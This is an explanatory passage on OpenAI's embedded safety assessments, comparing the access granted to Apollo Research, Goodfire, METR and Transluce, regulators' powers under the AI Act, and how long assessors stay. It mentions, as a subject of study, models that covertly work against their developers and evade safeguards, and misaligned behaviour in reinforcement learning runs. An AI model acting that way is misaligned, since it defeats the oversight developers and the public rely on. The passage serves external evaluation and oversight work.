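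In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access to models and records |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
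| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Analysis of model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, training transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, transcripts, safety case documents |

Only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has terms that explicitly cover model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may well improve OpenAI's training, but its main purpose isn't to give the public an independent check.

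METR and Apollo can use several checkpoints, so they could measure behavioural drift. To measure internal drift, they would also need permission to record activations, and for a matched benign control they would need permission to train another version of the model. Apollo's terms include the tools and computing power needed for independent testing, which might cover some of this, but the terms don't mention activations.

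Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, doesn't list weights or activations among what its staff may use. Staff can request more access, and Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. They will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement with OpenAI bars them from publishing results about such models. Drift measurements from an internal model could therefore be shared with the OpenAI board's safety committee, which will receive the unredacted findings, but not with the public.

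NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers consider the programme far short of what the company promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Even employee-level access might not be enough to record activations, because OpenAI limits access to the parameters of unreleased models to authorised personnel. An outsider would need that specific permission as well.

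The AI Act gives regulators stronger formal powers. It lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", to check compliance or investigate serious risks. This wording doesn't mention activations or weights, though "technical means" seems broad enough to include them. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026.

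The length of access also matters, because models keep changing after an assessor leaves. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months.
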